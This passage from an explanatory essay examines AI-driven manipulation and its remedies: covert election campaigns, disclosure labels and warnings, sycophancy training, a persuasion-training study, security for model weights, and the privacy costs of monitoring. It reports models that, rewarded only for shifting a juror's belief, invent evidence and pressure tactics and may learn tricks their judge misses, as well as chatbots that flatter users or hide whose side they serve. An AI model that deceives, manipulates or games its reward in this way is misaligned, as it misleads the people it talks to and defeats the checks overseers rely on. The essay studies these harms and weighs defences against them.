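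Bernardi and colleagues apply the same three steps to election manipulation. To avoid it, governments can make interference a crime, and platforms can ask new users to prove they are human. The criminal law would probably do little in the referendum, because the contractor works abroad. To defend against manipulation, they suggest public awareness campaigns, tools that detect AI content, and provenance records, which show where a photo or recording came from. Provenance records would help against a forged recording like the one about La Paz's water, but not against a fake neighbour who chats about football.

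Bernardi and colleagues propose impartial investigations and, in extreme cases, a new vote. Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have rerun elections. An investigation would help most if the losing side disputes the result or wrongly claims there was a campaign. A rerun could undo a changed result, but Bernardi and colleagues want robust evidence first, and a campaign that moved 0.2% of the vote would probably leave too little evidence. A rerun would also give the contractor another chance to influence voters.

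Society has to keep adapting as AI changes, so the framework includes a repeating cycle. Officials identify and assess the risks, identify and assess possible responses, then put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep going through this cycle, which is narrower than the ability to withstand a shock. They warn that adaptation can be slow, as it was with smoking, where governments took decades to act after the dangers were widely understood.

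Measuring whether a mitigation worked is the hardest step for diffuse harms. If the electoral commission warns voters about fake neighbours and nobody then finds any, the warning may have worked or there may have been no campaign. Expert opinion doesn't help much either, since the panel on AI swarms rated none of its 39 countermeasures both effective and feasible. AISI plans to stress-test possible mitigations, from technical safeguards to policies, to find out which work in practice. So far the best evidence comes from experiments on individual users.

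### Labels, warnings and lessons

Telling people that they are talking to an AI seems to make almost no difference to how much it persuades them. Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required chatbot providers to tell people this since 2 August 2026. In the week before that date, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested labels on 1,500 British adults, who each talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. The chatbot shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent one. The label told people little that was new, because at least 98% in every group knew that they had talked to a chatbot. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for written messages in a 2024 American experiment. The messages moved opinions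 by 9.74 points on average, with no significant difference between those labelled as written by an AI, those labelled as written by a human expert, and those with no label.

Telling people what the AI is trying to do works much better. A third group in the British experiment also saw the chatbot's instructions, which specified its side, its method, and that it should hide its aim. The shift fell to 6.3 points. These people didn't leave early; if anything, they talked to the chatbot slightly longer. The property company's chatbot tells tenants only true things about the tram but conceals whose side it is on. Tenants who knew its side would probably be harder to persuade. But Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and they want disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

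A general warning may work nearly as well, and it doesn't need the company's cooperation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some participants that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, warnings cut the persuasive effect by 48%, or about two points on a 100-point scale. Also telling participants which side the model would take made no significant difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI as a whole.

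In the high estimate for the referendum, the covert campaign changed about 29,000 votes. If every voter read a warning that worked this well, that number would fall to about 15,000. If only 30% of voters read the warning, it would fall to about 25,000. These reductions are probably optimistic, because participants read the warning just before the conversation, while a voter might have seen a poster months earlier. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also expect that people may stop noticing disclosures they see every day.

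Lessons about manipulation are easier to spread widely. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) describes a field experiment that used 90-second YouTube advertisements to show about 5.4 million people weakened examples of tricks such as scapegoating. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a meta-analysis of 33 experiments found that such lessons help people tell good information from bad without making them distrust everything. But in five other studies, people who learned about emotional manipulation got better at spotting it, and got better at judging what was true only when researchers also reminded them to think about accuracy. Most of this evidence concerns posts and videos, not conversations in which an AI can change its approach.

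The largest reduction in manipulation's effect came from warnings during the conversation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested an interface that highlights manipulative wording as it appears, names the tactic and describes what the AI may be trying to achieve. In the trial, 488 Americans asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that goal without the interface and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. However, every participant talked to a manipulative AI, so the trial can't show how often the interface would put people off good advice. A company that makes its own assistant manipulate users isn't going to flag the manipulation, so someone else would have to provide the tool.

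Warning labels seem not to reduce the influence of flattering chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real quarrel with a chatbot that always took their side. Participants who saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again. But they were about as sure that they were in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. This may be because a warning prompts people to examine an argument, whereas flattery works by making them feel understood, which the banner didn't change. If so, a company could add a banner and cite lower trust scores as proof that it worked, without reducing the harm.

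Labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI-generated images made people less likely to believe false claims that used those images. The labels also made people more likely to believe false claims that used human-made images, and to doubt true claims that used labelled images.

### Changing the model

If warnings don't protect people from flattery, developers have to make models flatter less, but they have a commercial reason not to. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Developers can also miss the problem before release, as OpenAI did with an update to GPT-4o that it began withdrawing on 28 April 2025 because the model had become too flattering.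 In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to change its training, expand its tests and let more users try new versions before release.

Anthropic has reported some progress in reducing flattery. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), its classifier found flattery in 9% of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. After training on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 showed half the rate of flattery that Opus 4.6 did in conversations about relationships, and Anthropic saw improvements in other subjects too. It measured the model's behavior but not whether users made better decisions.

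To reduce flattery, developers may need to change supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, as well as how they use people's ratings of its replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) followed several models through training and found that flattery generally increased most during supervised fine-tuning, so a developer that changed only how it uses ratings could miss much of the problem.

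Manipulation is harder to train away when the model's job is to persuade. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had two small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, using a fixed list of evidence. Another model played the juror and reported how likely it was to convict. When training rewarded only the change in the juror's belief, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six with a stubborn juror. Nobody had told the models to lie. The researchers then added a penalty. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward became:

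reward = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of manipulative strategies used

Under this rule, a lie is worth telling if it raises the juror's belief by 0.4, but not if it raises it by 0.2. After training, the two models used 57% and 55% fewer manipulative strategies than before, but they also gained less persuasive power. The smaller model's effect on the juror grew by 27%, compared with roughly 75% when training rewarded belief alone. The results were better when the models first learned from honest arguments by a stronger model. Two simpler methods worked less well. Written instructions about which strategies to avoid helped at first, but their effect wore off as training went on. Models that learned to recognise invented evidence with almost perfect accuracy still invented it in their own arguments.

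The penalty reduced pressure on the juror more than it reduced falsehoods. This may be partly because it counted each strategy only once per trial, so a model that had invented one piece of evidence could invent five more without a further penalty. The same model also served as juror, judged the strategies during training, and judged the final results, so the trained models may have learned some tricks that it doesn't detect. Wei and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works with human listeners or the largest models. The method still matters because companies now train models to negotiate and sell, and rewarding them for closing deals could teach them to use pressure and falsehoods too.

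Fixing one fault doesn't fix the others either. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026), researchers made models more and less flattering and gave them 296 clearly harmful requests. The less flattering models didn't consistently refuse more of them, so a developer that has trained away flattery still has to deal with misuse.

### Does slower harm justify lighter security?

If someone stole the model's weights, none of the developer's safeguards would work, because the thief could remove its safety training and would not be using a monitored account. Google DeepMind nonetheless recommends only moderate protection for a model that reaches its capability threshold for manipulation. The recommended standard, "Security Level 2+", builds on the second level of a scale by the research organisation RAND. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks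 and round-the-clock incident response. For a model that could automate AI research, Google DeepMind recommends level 4. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that earlier versions recommended only level 2 against misuse.

As described earlier, Google DeepMind argues against stricter security partly because manipulation does its harm slowly. That is true of a gradual loss of trust but not of every kind of manipulation. If someone stole a model six weeks before a referendum, the country would have only six weeks to respond, and a fraudster with the same model could start deceiving people on the first day. Even when harm is slow, the extra time helps only if someone notices the problem early enough to act.

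The company's other reason, that society can defend itself, depends on defences that are still mostly experimental. In the trials, warnings removed about half of the effect for people who read them, and the tool that removed 78% is a research prototype. Disclosure of a chatbot's purpose doesn't protect people from thieves, because thieves won't disclose it. The framework's entry on manipulation doesn't specify which social defences are meant or who should build them.

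Still, the recommendation may be right. The company says elsewhere that higher security has limited value if other public models are about as capable and less well protected, which is probably often the case for persuasion. It doesn't mention that a stolen model comes without an audience, and the referendum estimate depended more on how many voters would talk to the accounts than on how persuasive the accounts were. Both are better arguments than slowness. They would fail if one model became far more persuasive than anything people could download, so the company should check for this with each release.

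### Restrict models or strengthen society?

Bernardi and colleagues think restrictions on models will become less effective, though they don't oppose them. One reason is that training is getting cheaper. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than GPT-3 required. Some developers release models without safeguards, and small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from models they download. Restrictions also block good uses.

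In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so it is better to stop fraud later, for example in the recipient's email filter. They also argue that limiting powerful AI to a few companies is hard to enforce and makes society more fragile. If everyone depends on a few closely guarded models, a single failure affects them all, and the companies that own the models gain a great deal of power. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have many defenders with access to good tools.

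Those who favour restrictions can reply that resilience takes time to build, and that restrictions provide that time. Bernardi and colleagues themselves recommend releasing models in stages for this reason. Supporters of restrictions can also reply that some damage has to be prevented before society has adapted, and that it is unfair for a company to earn money from a model while schools, councils and electoral commissions pay to adapt to it.

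The email example is convincing for messages that pass through someone else's system. It is weaker for a private conversation with an assistant, which has no filter between the model and the user, so only the developer could step in. The choice therefore depends again on the source of the harm. Society will have to provide most of the defense against operators who run downloaded models, and nearly all of it for the planning office, since no plausible restriction would stop a chatbot from writing a decent letter. But when the harm comes from the company's own instruction or training, it makes little sense to teach millions of users to resist something that one company could change.

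### What the remedies cost

Warnings may weaken useful persuasion as well as harmful. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and Orchinik and Rand leave open whether their warning would have made this less effective. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions also thought worse of the campaign behind it and supported stronger penalties against it. A health agency that disclosed it wanted people to get vaccinated might lose half its effect, while a dishonest campaign that disclosed nothing would lose none. This is another argument for enforcing disclosure, because a voluntary rule would mainly penalise honest campaigns.

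Monitoring accounts means examining the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an assistant has ten million users, 500 of whom work for influence operations. A detector that catches 90% of the operators and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users will flag 450 operators and about 10,000 innocent people. Someone must either read those people's conversations, which may be about their health or marriage, or ban the accounts without reading them. Wider sharing between companies would also spread these mistakes. None of the trials measured whether users who know about monitoring stop asking sensitive questions.

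Identity checks shut some real people out of public debate. If platforms demanded official documents from the country's two million voters and 3% had none that the platforms accepted, 60,000 people would be excluded, about twice the high estimate of how many the covert campaign could win over. They could still vote, but people without papers are often poor, young or recent arrivals, and some people with papers have good reasons to stay anonymous. A well-funded operator can also hire real people to pass the check, as the dating-app studio did for its video calls. A narrower rule would do less damage. For example, the planning office could ask for identification only from people who send more than a few submissions a month, and let a local library vouch for anyone without documents.
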